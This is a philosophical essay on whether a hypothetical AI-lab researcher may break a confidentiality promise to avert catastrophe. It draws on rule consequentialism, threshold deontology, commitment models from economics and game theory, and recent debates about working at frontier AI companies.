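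This reply defends rules only as aids, which Smart accepts. He disagrees with rule consequentialists about cases where the calculation is trustworthy. In his example, a man promises a friend dying on a desert island that he will give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue he could secretly give it to a hospital, which would do more good with it. Smart thinks the man should do so, though he admits that he would probably keep the promise himself and that anyone who found out would be right to condemn the breach. Rawls considers a similar promise, known only to a son and his dying father. Rawls argues that if the son asked whether the practice of promising should accept "it was for the best" as an excuse for breaking such a promise, he would see that it should not, because people could then no longer make a kind of promise they often want.

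This looks incoherent to critics, since the theory chooses rules for their consequences and then requires people to follow them even when breaking them would have better consequences. Hooker answers that a rule consequentialist need not ultimately aim to do the most good. She may want to act in ways that she can defend impartially, and think that the best code provides the defence. Rajczi, in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, grants that this answer defeats the most common forms of the objection. But it helps the researcher little if she joined the lab to prevent a catastrophe and judges her choices by that aim. Only facts about her own errors and other people's trust can then persuade her to follow a rule.

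Another objection, from David Lyons's *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), is that rule consequentialism collapses into case-by-case calculation. Whenever a lie would do more good than the truth, following "don't lie except in cases like this" would have better results than following "don't lie". The same is true of every other useful exception, and a rule containing them all would permit exactly what an act consequentialist would do. Hooker replies that he compares codes by the results of people accepting them, rather than the results of complying with them. Nobody could learn endless exceptions, and people who knew that others were always adding new ones would stop trusting each other.

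That reply works against an endless list of exceptions but does not rule out a short one. An employee could easily learn to keep her employer's secrets except when reporting a serious danger to a regulator, and a company could plan with that rule in mind. The ideal code may therefore require less secrecy from the researcher than her confidentiality agreement does.

### When others do not follow the code

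A moral code that would work well if 90% of people accepted it may work badly when only a few people follow it. Philosophers call this the partial compliance objection, and *Rule-consequentialism* (Hooker 1990) discusses it. For example, the best code might tell every AI lab to stop at a certain level of danger. But if only one lab stops, the field loses its most careful developer and the others carry on.

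Hooker's 90% leaves room for rules about people who reject the code, but these are mainly rules about punishment, and a lab cannot punish its rivals. Donald Regan's more practical proposal, in *Utilitarianism and co-operation*, is that people should find out who else is willing to cooperate, and then do together whatever is best given how the rest will behave. Hayward, in *Doing Our Best?*, similarly argues that moral agents who think about their options collectively can make better outcomes available than strict act-utilitarians can. On this approach, the careful lab would look for others willing to stop, and could promise to stop if they did. The lab could still use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse, so outsiders would need to be able to check whether the condition had been met.

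### Whether the disaster rule releases the researcher

Read literally, Hooker's disaster rule covers this case. Hooker says the rule applies only when there is a "very much larger difference" in expected value than the slight gain that would satisfy an act consequentialist. Saving 80,000 lives by breaking one promise is such a difference, and so is saving the 16,000 left after she allows for the chance that the leak does harm.

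But the rule would release nearly everyone else in her field too, since even a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction is worth thousands of lives in expectation. Hooker argues that his disaster rule does not turn the theory back into act consequentialism, because it applies only to very large differences in outcome. People working on AI risk can find such differences in ordinary decisions, and a rule that released them all would destroy the assurance that the code exists to protect, so it would probably fail his own test.

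The best code would more likely have a narrower rule, covering dangers that are probable, close and visible to people other than the promise-breaker. Hooker concedes that defining a disaster is complicated, particularly when the rule competes with different prohibitions. Rawls similarly accepts the excuse that keeping a promise would have had "extremely severe" consequences, but he does not give promisers a general liberty to weigh each case. A researcher with test results showing an imminent mass killing would have that excuse, but the researcher in the example would not, because she estimates a 99,999 in 100,000 chance that leaking would make no difference.

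A critic can object that a theory based on expected value should not ignore small chances of extinction. If researchers who felt sure were right often enough, the broader rule would do more good even after labs stopped trusting their staff. The ideal code's answer therefore depends on the same unknown success rate as Hare's. Whether a large enough harm overrides constraints is a separate dispute.

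### Breaking the law openly

Rawls says that a person who questions the rules of a practice takes on a different role, "the office of a reformer", though he leaves aside whether she is entitled to that role. Civil disobedience is one way to act as a reformer. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls defines it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy.

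Open civil disobedience fits rule consequentialism better than secret lawbreaking. Other people can see which law the protester is breaking and why, so they can answer her and still rely on her in other matters. She may also accept the penalty, which people with weak reasons may be unwilling to do. A general permission to break the law openly would still be dangerous, because supporters of bad causes would use it too. The best code might allow open disobedience only against serious harms, and only after legal means have failed.

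If the researcher leaked under her own name and accepted dismissal and a lawsuit, she would come closer to civil disobedience than an anonymous leaker would. But unlike a blockade at a lab's gates, which police can clear, her leak could not be undone once rivals had read the technical plans. She could instead openly refuse to work on the plans and resign, which would reveal no secrets and would ordinarily break neither her promise nor the law.

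## Whether catastrophic stakes override moral constraints

Rule consequentialists defend keeping promises on the grounds that the practice benefits everyone. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as torturing an innocent person or breaking one's word, can be wrong even when they would have the best results. Robert Nozick called such limits side constraints, meaning that they restrict how a person may pursue a goal and are not weighed against it. A researcher who sees her promise of confidentiality this way need not estimate how often confident leakers turn out to be right, but she still has to ask whether the constraint holds when everyone alive is threatened.

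### When a constraint gives way

Nozick asked in a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether people may violate side constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question. The usual example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, is a hidden nuclear device that will kill a million people unless somebody tortures an innocent person. Absolutists would still refuse to torture. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which becomes almost literal when the danger is extinction. Many people find this absolutism fanatical. McMahan opposes torture in *Torture in Principle and in Practice* (2008) but thinks the case against it cannot plausibly be absolutist.

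The legal philosopher Michael Moore calls himself a threshold deontologist. In *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), which discusses an Israeli commission that had largely defended the security service's past methods of interrogating terrorist suspects, he holds that nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, even if that would produce the better result. But he thinks the same act becomes permissible, and perhaps obligatory, once enough people would otherwise die. He also thinks the case for breaking a moral constraint is stronger when doing so averts something horrible than when it makes people very well off. By that standard, a lab that breaks its word to avert a catastrophe has a better excuse than one that does so to bring about cures and abundance.

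Larry Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, objects that nobody can say where the threshold lies. If a thousand lives justify torture, it is hard to explain why nine hundred do not. A threshold also has strange implications for cases just below it. If the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are about to die, nobody may kill an innocent man to save them. But someone who puts one more person in danger brings the total to 1,000, and may then kill the man to save them all, including the person she endangered.

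It is also unclear how to reason past the threshold. If the threshold is 1,000 lives and 1,001 people are at risk, a person might return to simple counting and kill 900 to save them, or she might keep giving her own killings extra weight. Some threshold deontologists use a sliding scale, on which graver wrongs need larger stakes. On such a scale, someone who will kill one person only to save 1,000 behaves like a consequentialist who counts each of her own killings as 1,000 deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two views may give the same verdict in every case.

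Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, denies that thresholds are an arbitrary addition to deontology. He thinks a person should always do what her most stringent obligation requires. The duty not to torture is more stringent than the duty to save lives when few lives are at stake, but less stringent when many are, so the same principle applies above and below the threshold. A defender can add that a threshold can be real without being precise, just as heaps exist though nobody can say how many grains make one. But comparing duties by their stringency looks much like the weighing that side constraints were supposed to exclude.

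In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer applied the idea to Britain's deliberate bombing of German cities, which Britain knew would kill civilians. He argued that a country may do this only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and exceptionally horrifying. Britain could claim such an emergency in 1940, when it faced Nazi Germany alone and had no other way to strike at it, but not once the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting on its side. The raids went on until 1945, and most of the civilians died after Britain could no longer claim an emergency. Walzer also doubted that private individuals have as much latitude as political communities, so the researcher could hardly claim a supreme emergency by Walzer's standard.

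### Tiny chances of an enormous harm

Those examples involve people who will certainly or probably die. The researcher has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone. If the threshold is 1,000 lives and she counts expected lives, her 80,000 is 80 times the threshold. Any act that she thinks lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 8 million (1,000 ÷ 8 billion) would also exceed it. On a sliding scale, the threshold for breaking a promise should be lower than the threshold for killing. If it is ten lives, an act that she thinks lowers the risk by more than one in 800 million is enough. The threshold therefore has the same problem as Hooker's disaster rule, because it would release nearly everyone who works on AI risk from the constraint.

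Threshold deontology then gives the same advice as naive consequentialism. Raising the threshold doesn't help much, since the researcher would still be allowed to leak if it were 50,000 lives. Anyone who wants to keep the constraint has to change what counts towards the threshold.

One repair is to require that the breach be very likely to avert the harm. The researcher's leak fails this test. She put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, and she thinks that even if one were otherwise certain, her leak would prevent it only once in 10,000 times. Walzer did not require the remedy to be nearly certain to work. He described the bombing as a wager, because Britain was plainly in danger but it was unclear what the raids would achieve.

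A strict requirement like this has odd results of its own. Suppose that a breach must have at least a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe, and that a hundred employees could each cut the risk by half a percentage point by disclosing different documents. None of them may do so, although together they would cut the risk by 50 points. They could avoid this by judging their plan jointly, but each would then have to convince 99 colleagues. A person acting alone would still have to stay silent, even with a 9% chance of saving everyone, or 720 million lives in expectation.

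Another condition is necessity, meaning that no route that respects the constraint would work. This rules out many breaches with little loss, because a worried employee can usually object internally, go to a regulator or resign in public. But she has to judge for herself whether those routes are too slow, and if she already wants to leak, she is likely to decide that they are. Walzer's condition that the danger be imminent makes sense because other remedies may still work while there is time. But the last good chance to stop a dangerous AI system could come months before outsiders can see the danger. If "imminent" is relaxed to mean "the last chance to act", each person can decide that the last chance has come. Requiring proof that the breach would work would amount to absolutism, since nobody has ever averted extinction by leaking and so nobody could supply the proof.

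The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that expected-value reasoning may give implausible weight to small probabilities of outcomes such as human extinction. Someone who ignored any change in risk smaller than one in 1,000 would not leak, but she might not do safety research either, since one person's research probably changes the risk by less than that. She can avoid this result by relying on expected value only when no moral constraint is at stake, which lets her take the safety job for its small chance of mattering. She would break a constraint only if a harm would probably happen otherwise and breaking the constraint would probably prevent it. This fits Nozick's idea of side constraints, which leave a person free to pursue her goal in any way that does not violate them.

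A more mathematical repair caps how much good consequences can count. Suppose that saving lives can never be worth more than 100 units, however many are saved, and that breaking the promise counts as 1 unit of harm. A 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone is then worth at most 0.001 units, so the researcher keeps her promise. She would need at least a 1% chance of averting the catastrophe for leaking to make sense. If killing an innocent person counts as 1,000 units of harm, no number of lives saved can justify an act that is certain to kill one, but saving enough people can justify up to a 10% risk of doing so.

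A drawback of the ceiling is that it makes very large death tolls almost equally bad. If the maximum is 100 units and saving a million people is worth 90, then saving them for certain is better than an 89% chance of saving 8 billion. People who work on extinction because they think it far worse than other disasters cannot easily accept that.

### Absolute rules when the facts are uncertain

An absolutist needs no threshold for how much is at stake, but she needs one for how likely an act is to break a rule. Driving a friend to the airport carries some chance of killing a pedestrian, and nobody thinks an absolute rule against killing forbids the trip. *Duty and Doubt* says that much of moral philosophy has paid too little attention to such uncertainty. The obvious fix is to permit an act if the chance that it breaks the rule is below some limit.

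Frank Jackson and Michael Smith invented a case to show what goes wrong when an absolute prohibition is applied using a probability limit. Two skiers are about to trigger separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people, and a marksman can stop them only by shooting them. He may kill a deliberate murderer but never an innocent person, and he doesn't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing. Suppose he may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is at most 10%, and each skier has a 6% chance of being innocent. He may shoot either one, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is about 11.6% (1 − 0.94²). The result is stranger if one bullet could kill both, because he might then be allowed two separate shots but not the single one.

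The same arithmetic can apply to AI companies. Suppose a company refuses to release any model with more than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and it releases ten models with a 0.9% chance each. It never breaks its rule, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe is about 8.6%.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply to Jackson and Smith that the limit should apply to each possible victim separately. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, since neither faces more than a 6% risk of being an innocent victim. This reply doesn't help with the company, because the same people face all ten risks. Michael Huemer adds that limits for each person favour spreading danger across many people, since they would allow someone to expose a hundred people to a 9% risk each, which would almost certainly harm somebody, but not to expose one person to an 11% risk.

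Setting the limit is a further problem. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive it from more basic principles and gets 50% in the simplest kind of case. Few people would want a company to apply a 50% limit to a danger facing everyone alive.

An absolutist could avoid setting a limit by always choosing the act least likely to break the rule, whatever the consequences. But then a researcher who was unsure what her agreement covered, as the researchers whom OpenAI fired say they were, could hardly discuss safety with an outsider, because any conversation might reveal a secret. Small probabilities would override everything else in favour of silence, just as they did in favour of leaking when she counted expected lives.

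### The lines that AI safety advocates draw

AI safety advocates use the term "deontological bar" for a bright line that one should not cross even when crossing it seems beneficial. In the 2026 blog post *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander tried to work out which bars apply to the advocates themselves. Some help the least irresponsible labs, hoping that those labs will build superintelligence more carefully than their competitors would. Others campaign for a pause or a ban. Each camp is a little worried that the other is crossing a bar.

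Critics of AI labs say the labs are racing to build something that might end the world. Supporting a company whose product has an 80% chance of doing so over one whose product has a 90% chance can still look like endorsing evil. Alexander mentions a Twitter poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be 10% less brutal than their colleagues. Critics of campaigners say that winning a national majority takes slogans and allies with other motives, such as people who just don't want a data centre near their homes. Organisers cannot fully control who joins, and even peaceful groups have to work hard to keep violent people out.

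Alexander tests several general rules. "Act as if everyone would do the same" would require Ukraine to disband its army. "Don't be the first to break a working norm" avoids that result, but it would let him exaggerate a charity's merits on his blog, since plenty of people already mislead readers online. He settles, without much confidence, on a rule against doing what would be bad if everyone did it, except when the norm has broken down so badly that anyone who keeps it will lose to those who don't.

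By this rule, he thinks, neither camp is currently crossing a bar. AI companies already employ tens of thousands of people, so any norm against supporting them has broken down, and few norms he can think of work worse than one against mass politics. He is still uneasy because the same reasoning seems to justify taking the guard's job. His exception also needs a threshold, which raises the objection Larry Alexander made to Moore about numbers of lives. He would not start misleading readers if honesty lost him 10% of his subscribers, but he cannot say how large a loss would justify it.

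His verdict on campaigning covers only mass politics as such. A campaigner who spread a frightening claim she believed false would break his rule, just as he would if he exaggerated the charity's merits.

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that whether such a bar applies to someone depends on what she believes and intends. Nobody would object to joining a company that used AI to help puppies, so the objection to joining a frontier lab depends on a belief that the lab could cause extreme harm. On this view, the employee must hold that belief herself. A campaigner crosses a line if she intends something dishonest or extreme, but not merely because her critics expect it. Critics who think an employee underestimates the danger should tell her that, instead of accusing her of breaking a rule that binds only people who share their beliefs.

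Commenters objected that rules are useful because they coordinate people with different beliefs, and that "thou shalt not kill" gets weaker with every qualification. The author answered that people already read intention into that commandment, since they condemn murder but still drive cars, which can kill people by accident. This seems right about murder, but it protects frontier labs less than one might expect, because Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly would satisfy the belief condition. The condition also gives people a reason not to think about the danger, since a manager who never considers it never forms the belief that would bind him.

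### Whether working at a frontier lab crosses a line

Some critics of the labs think it is obvious that nobody may build a machine that could kill everyone, even if other people are building one too. They argue that if several people are planning to murder a man, someone else may not join them on the grounds that she is slightly less likely than the others to succeed. Defenders of lab work compare it to a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. The critics answer that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and the labs do not have the consent of the people they endanger.

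Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. This principle explains why consent might matter for AI development but not for driving. Drivers endanger each other, but most people gain from being able to drive. It is harder to say this of a few companies that endanger everyone without any public agreement on the terms. Some critics would be less opposed to a lab that announced it might be building a doomsday machine and lobbied hard for governments to shut down the whole industry, itself included.

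The two sides can disagree even when they accept the same facts. Suppose that other companies have a 20% chance of causing extinction if a careful lab stays out. If the lab joins, their risk falls to 15%, but the lab has a 4% chance of causing extinction itself. The total risk falls to 19%, which saves 80 million lives in expectation, so a consequentialist who trusts the numbers would join.

The 80 million lives that the lab would save on net are the difference between 400 million expected deaths it would prevent and 320 million it would cause. A threshold deontologist might say that 80 million lives are far above any threshold, but if the lab gives deaths it causes even 1.3 times the weight of deaths it fails to prevent, it should stay out. High stakes normally weaken a constraint, but here breaking the constraint could itself cause the catastrophe.

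Some deontologists would judge the lab's staff more leniently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that the strictest prohibitions apply to intended harm, so good results may justify an act that merely risks harm. Some also exempt acts that only help somebody else cause harm. An employee who works solely on making models safer has a good claim to both exemptions. But if merely risking harm is always exempt, the constraint gives little protection against reckless companies, since hardly anybody at one intends a disaster.

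Joe Carlsmith's case is difficult for both sides, because he accepts most of what the critics say about the danger and took a job at Anthropic anyway. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains that after years of studying AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he is joining the company to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's whole future in the double digits, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic will cause such a disaster or play an important role in it. He also believes that no private company should be able to impose this risk. If a moral prohibition on such work depends on the actor's own beliefs, it would apply to him.

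He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. His main reason is that a frontier company can do things outsiders cannot, such as setting an example on safety testing and sharing credible evidence of danger. He doesn't think Anthropic's overall effect settles whether he should work there, since one person can do good inside an institution that does harm overall. He also accepts that a job might do good and still be morally impermissible. He doesn't try to work through that question in detail, and relies on a "reasonably strong intuition" that some people he knows at AI companies are right to work there.

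Carlsmith believes that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that somebody else might build it anyway. He considers the argument that each lab should act as it wants all labs to act, which would mean stopping. He replies that some competitors intend to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's choice could not be part of a policy that all labs share. This is close to Scott Alexander's exception for broken norms. The reply is reasonable if such competitors exist, but every lab can claim that another lab is one of them.

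One reader called Carlsmith's post a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and suggested that he could do more good by working towards an international treaty. Carlsmith had argued that the world needs safety research as well as restraint, and that companies can help bring about restraint. But he chose not to explain how he had compared the job with his other options, so readers cannot check that part of his reasoning. On LessWrong, another reader asked why he was willing to take shares in Anthropic. The reader argued that someone who evaluates the principles behind Claude should not stand to lose a fortune by concluding that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith says he will try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, but he admits that some risk of bias remains.

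He also thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader asked him what conditions would make that the right decision. If Anthropic published such conditions in advance, outsiders could tell when they had been met. Otherwise, the decision will fall to people who stand to lose a great deal by stopping.

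## Models of commitment: when keeping a promise pays

A company that publishes in advance the conditions under which it will stop gives up some freedom to judge the matter when the time comes. Hare favored giving up such freedom because people reason badly under stress. Economists have found another reason, which would apply even to someone who never made a mistake.

### The planner who always chooses well

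Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, imagined a government that wants what is best for society and knows what its policies will do. In each period it picks the best policy for the situation it faces, taking the whole future into account. They showed that this government will usually do worse than one bound by a rule, because people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow, but tomorrow the government will treat those actions as fixed.

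Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, it is best to protect them. If people knew that the government would never build dams, they would live elsewhere. But they know that it will do whatever is best at the time, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build dams and levees. Society ends up worse off than if nobody had built there, even though each decision about the dams is correct.

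The general argument needs only two periods. By the second period, the public has already made its first-period choices, so the planner picks her policy without considering its effect on them. If she had chosen that policy at the start, she would also have considered how expecting it would affect those choices. The two methods lead to the same policy only if the later policy has no effect on earlier choices, or if that effect makes no difference to the social good.

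Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation, and some invented numbers show how the loss arises. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and falls one point for each point of inflation above them. Suppose also that the harm to society equals the square of the inflation rate plus four times the unemployment rate.

| Inflation people expect | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Cost |
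|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 20 |
| 0% | 2% | 3% | 16 |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 24 |
| 2% | 0% | 7% | 28 |

If people expect no inflation, the planner does best to surprise them with 2%. Once they learn to expect 2%, unemployment returns to 5% and the loss settles at 24. Reconsidering doesn't help her, because cutting inflation to zero would now raise the loss to 28. A law fixing inflation at zero would have kept the loss at 20.

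The researcher with the dangerous plans is in a similar position, even if her estimate of 80,000 lives is exactly right. By the time she calculates, the lab has already shown her the plans, so she leaves that decision out of her calculation. A lab that expected her to reason this way might never have shown them to her. The lab doesn't have to predict her perfectly, since Kydland and Prescott need only assume that people have some idea of how a policymaker's decisions change with circumstances.

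In one simulation in "Rules Rather than Discretion", planners repeatedly estimated how firms responded to a tax credit and then chose the best policy given that estimate. The economy improved for two rounds, then deteriorated, and finally did much worse than if the planners had left the credit unchanged. Leaks from AI labs might mislead people in the same way if the early ones worked well before labs had time to adjust.

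Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. People who fear AI could easily declare an emergency, and Walzer's exception for supreme emergencies has the same weakness.

### Whether others can tell

Parfit describes the same problem for a single person. He imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He offers the only other driver a large reward to take him home, but he can pay only when they arrive. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying will be worse for him, so he knows that he will not pay. The driver can tell, and leaves him in the desert.

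Deciding to pay would get him home, but Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To get home, he would have to become a person who keeps promises even at his own expense. An altruist could be stranded too, if he would rather send the reward to famine relief than pay a driver who does not need it.

The loss depends on how well other people can tell whether the person making the promise will keep it. Suppose that a safety group asks a company for its internal test results and promises to keep them secret. If the company shares them and the group keeps its word, the deal is worth 5 to the cause of reducing AI risk. If the group publishes them, the result is worth 7. If the company refuses, the value is 0. Once the group has the results, it does better by publishing them.

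Now suppose that the company spots a group that intends to publish with probability q and turns it away. Planning to break the promise is then worth 7(1 − q), while keeping it is worth 5, so keeping it is better when q is greater than 2/7, or about 29%. This holds even if the company fails to spot seven in ten of the groups that plan to break their promise.

This calculation leaves out honest groups that the company wrongly suspects. If the company judges honest and dishonest groups correctly with the same probability a, keeping the promise is worth 5a and breaking it is worth 7(1 − a). Keeping is then worth more only when a is above 7/12, or about 58%. Wapner (2024) reports estimates that the best current lie detection is 70 to 80% accurate, both at catching lies and at clearing honest people, but warns that accuracy is hard to measure. At 70%, keeping is worth 3.5 and breaking 2.1. But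 a company meeting a safety group has no lie detector, and 58% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The reply that people are easier to read than they think therefore works only if they are a good deal easier to read. That is more plausible between colleagues of many years than between strangers. A promise to keep a secret for years is especially hard to judge, because the person making it may not know what she would do if she came to believe that thousands of lives depended on breaking it. Parfit notes that a purely self-interested person may do best by appearing trustworthy without being so, and a consequentialist who can hide her intentions well has the same temptation.

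### Becoming trustworthy and acting on it

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that rational people would become trustworthy even if others could read them only imperfectly. A straightforward maximiser does whatever best serves her aims in each situation. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who are disposed to cooperate with her, even when cheating them would serve her better. According to MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that acquiring the constrained disposition is rational because it gives a person the best results she can practically get with others who have it, and that once she has it, acting on it is rational too.

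Parfit denies the last step. He imagines two people on an island, one of whom has a bomb and always carries out his threats, and so makes the other his slave. The slave would do well to become someone who visibly ignores threats, because threatening him would then be pointless. Suppose the man with the bomb forgets this and threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. The slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to become a person who refuses, but irrational to refuse. Railton judged Juan's extra trip to see Linda in a similar way, and a consequentialist could say the same about keeping a promise.

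The man with the bomb also gains from commitment, and a lab might gain in the same way if it could visibly bind itself to race ahead unless its rivals gave way. Showing that commitment benefits those who make it therefore does not by itself favour moral rules.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) casts doubt on whether people can commit themselves just by wanting to. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. A brain scanner will detect your intention, and the money will arrive in the morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to get it. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Since you know this at midnight, you cannot intend to drink. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we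 can believe.

When she signs her agreement, the researcher has an excellent reason to intend to keep the lab's secrets, because otherwise it may not hire her. But if she expects to have an overwhelming reason to leak them one day, she cannot sincerely intend to stay silent on that day. Kavka's billionaire forbids the obvious solution of arranging a penalty for not drinking. The researcher could agree to a penalty, such as heavy damages for any leak. But even damages that would ruin her are tiny beside 80,000 deaths, so they would do little to restrain a consequentialist who trusted her estimate.

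Kavka mentions that someone who takes pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself could win the million dollars, because she has a reason to drink that does not depend on the money. Railton's tennis player, who came to love the game itself, shows how people might acquire reasons like hers.

Another problem for Gauthier's argument is that other people can cheat too. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) revises the argument to allow for accidental exploitation, in which a cooperator trusts the wrong person. Suppose that a fifth of companies would give the safety group false results. A group that keeps its word loses 5 when this happens, and a group that planned to cheat gets nothing from these companies. Keeping is now worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3, and breaking is worth 0.8 × 7(1 − q). If we again ignore honest groups that the company wrongly suspects, q must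 exceed 46% for keeping to be worth more, up from 29%.

Franssen also argues that Gauthier's case may work only for one person entering a population of simple rule-followers, who do not choose their strategies. AI companies fit this description poorly, because they can change their behaviour in response to what others do. By 2013 Gauthier had stopped relying on constrained maximisation.

### Repeated dealings and the last round

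Partners who cannot judge a person's character can still watch what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that when people deal with each other repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Suppose the safety group asks for new test results every year, and the company never shares anything again after a breach.

Let d be the discount factor, which is how much next year's deal counts compared with this year's. It is lower if there may be no deal next year. Keeping every promise is worth 5 + 5d + 5d² + … = 5/(1 − d), while breaking the promise brings 7 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping is worth at least as much as breaking when d is at least 2/7, so even a group that counts next year a third as much as this year does better by keeping its word.

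The group needs a higher discount factor to keep its promise when a breach might go undetected, as could happen with an anonymous leak. If the company discovers a breach with probability p, d must be at least 2/(2 + 5p). When the company discovers one breach in ten, d must be at least 0.8.

Repeated dealings also fail if everybody knows when they will end. Suppose the tenth year's deal is the last. The group would gain by publishing the results that year, so the company will not share them. A breach in the ninth year then has no later consequences for the group, so the company will not share results that year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Kydland and Prescott note that a planner with no final period has no point from which to reason backwards.

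Real people do not always follow this reasoning. In a 1950 experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two colleagues of the researchers played a game of this kind a hundred times and often cooperated, though one pair of players is thin evidence. A constrained maximiser would cooperate even in the last round if she expected her partner to be one too, while a straightforward maximiser would not.

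### When the moment looks decisive

Many people who work on AI risk expect something like a last round. They think one company or one decision may soon settle how AI turns out for everyone, and that little they do afterwards will matter. If they are right, d is close to zero, and the threat of losing future deals gives them almost no reason to keep a promise.

Large stakes have the same effect. If breaking the promise is worth B, keeping it does better only when d is at least 1 − 5/B, which is 90% at B = 50 and 99.9% at B = 5,000. The same threshold applies to q, for detection, when the company never suspects honest groups.

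Suppose the researcher can save an expected 5,000 lives in each year that the lab trusts her. She expected leaking to save 16,000 lives after allowing for possible harm, so silence is better only if she expects more than 3.2 years of trusted work. If she expects AI to be beyond anybody's control in two years, she should leak. With her original figure of 80,000 lives, she would need to expect more than 16 years of trusted work for silence to be better.

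Other people's reactions can reverse this. If the lab responded to her leak by also shutting out three colleagues whose access is worth as much as hers, the expected loss from the leak would be 20,000 lives in the first year alone. Her example might also lead other employees to leak with weaker evidence, or it could encourage people with strong evidence to come forward, so imitation counts against leaking only if the imitators would do more harm than good.

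Nobody can be certain that a moment is decisive, which also favours keeping promises. In the example of the safety group, suppose that if the moment is ordinary, the deals will continue with d = 0.9. Keeping the promise is then worth 50 and breaking it is worth 7. If the moment is decisive, there is only one deal, and keeping the promise is worth 5 while breaking it is worth 7. The group should break its promise only if it is more than about 96% sure that the moment is decisive.

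This reply is much weaker if decisive moments also have higher stakes, as people who talk about them usually believe. If the decisive deal is worth a hundred times as much, 500 for keeping and 700 for breaking, the group needs to be only about 18% sure that the moment is decisive for breaking its promise to be worthwhile. Even if its estimates were perfectly calibrated, roughly four in five of the promises it broke at that level of confidence would be broken at ordinary moments, and its partners would soon stop believing it.

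They might stop sooner, because people who expect a decisive moment often say so publicly. A company that reads an advocate's prediction that the next two years will settle everything has reason to doubt any promise she might want to break when those years end. She has the same reason to doubt the company's pledges. Someone with these beliefs will find it hard to reassure others by pointing to what she would lose later, so they would need some other reason to trust her.

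### Christiano's rule

Paul Christiano, who researches how to align AI with human intentions, has tried to turn these ideas into a way of making everyday decisions. His earlier *Consequentialist-recommendation consequentialism* (Christiano, 2013) describes a theory that recommends whichever act would have the best consequences if the theory recommended it. If the theory recommended betraying a friend's confidence, the friend would not have confided in someone who follows it.

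Christiano (2016) gave the practical version three years later in *Integrity for consequentialists*. He compares the consequences of his options as usual, but pretends that choosing an option causes everyone to know that he is the kind of person who chooses it. When he considers telling someone's secret, he weighs the downside of that person never having told him. In the numerical example, this amounts to setting q at 1, so breaking the promise is worth nothing.

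Other people cannot really read him that well, but he argues that their expectations come from things such as his past conduct, his reputation, their experience of people like him, and their guesses about how he thinks. Together these influences account for all of their expectations, and he thinks each gives him some reason to act with integrity. Pretending that his choice controls their expectations therefore gives roughly the right answer.

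Part of Christiano's argument depends on updateless decision theory, a disputed theory on which a person should follow the policy that would have looked best before she learned what situation she was in. A person who counts only what her act will cause would leave out what the lab believed when it hired her, because she cannot change that. She would still have to count the effects on her later reputation and on the lab's trust in similar people.

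Christiano also argues that a low chance of discovery is less of an excuse than it seems. If Alice would notice Bob's bad behaviour only 5% of the time, she has reason to react about ten times as strongly as if she noticed it half the time. She needs a larger penalty to deter him, and she has fewer observations of how he behaves when he is unlikely to be caught. This is reasonable for small offences, but punishment has a limit. The company in the repeated example had already reached it by ending all future deals, so a breach it discovered only one time in ten was still much more tempting than one it always discovered.

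The rule is looser than a strict duty to keep promises. Christiano says a promise "just gets tallied up like any other cost or benefit". He would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would reveal something he wanted to hide. He thinks a rule against ever breaking one's word is too demanding, since the people he knows who take promises most seriously hardly ever make any. He also thinks it is not demanding enough, because someone who honours only the literal wording of her promises is not a much better ally than someone with no scruples.

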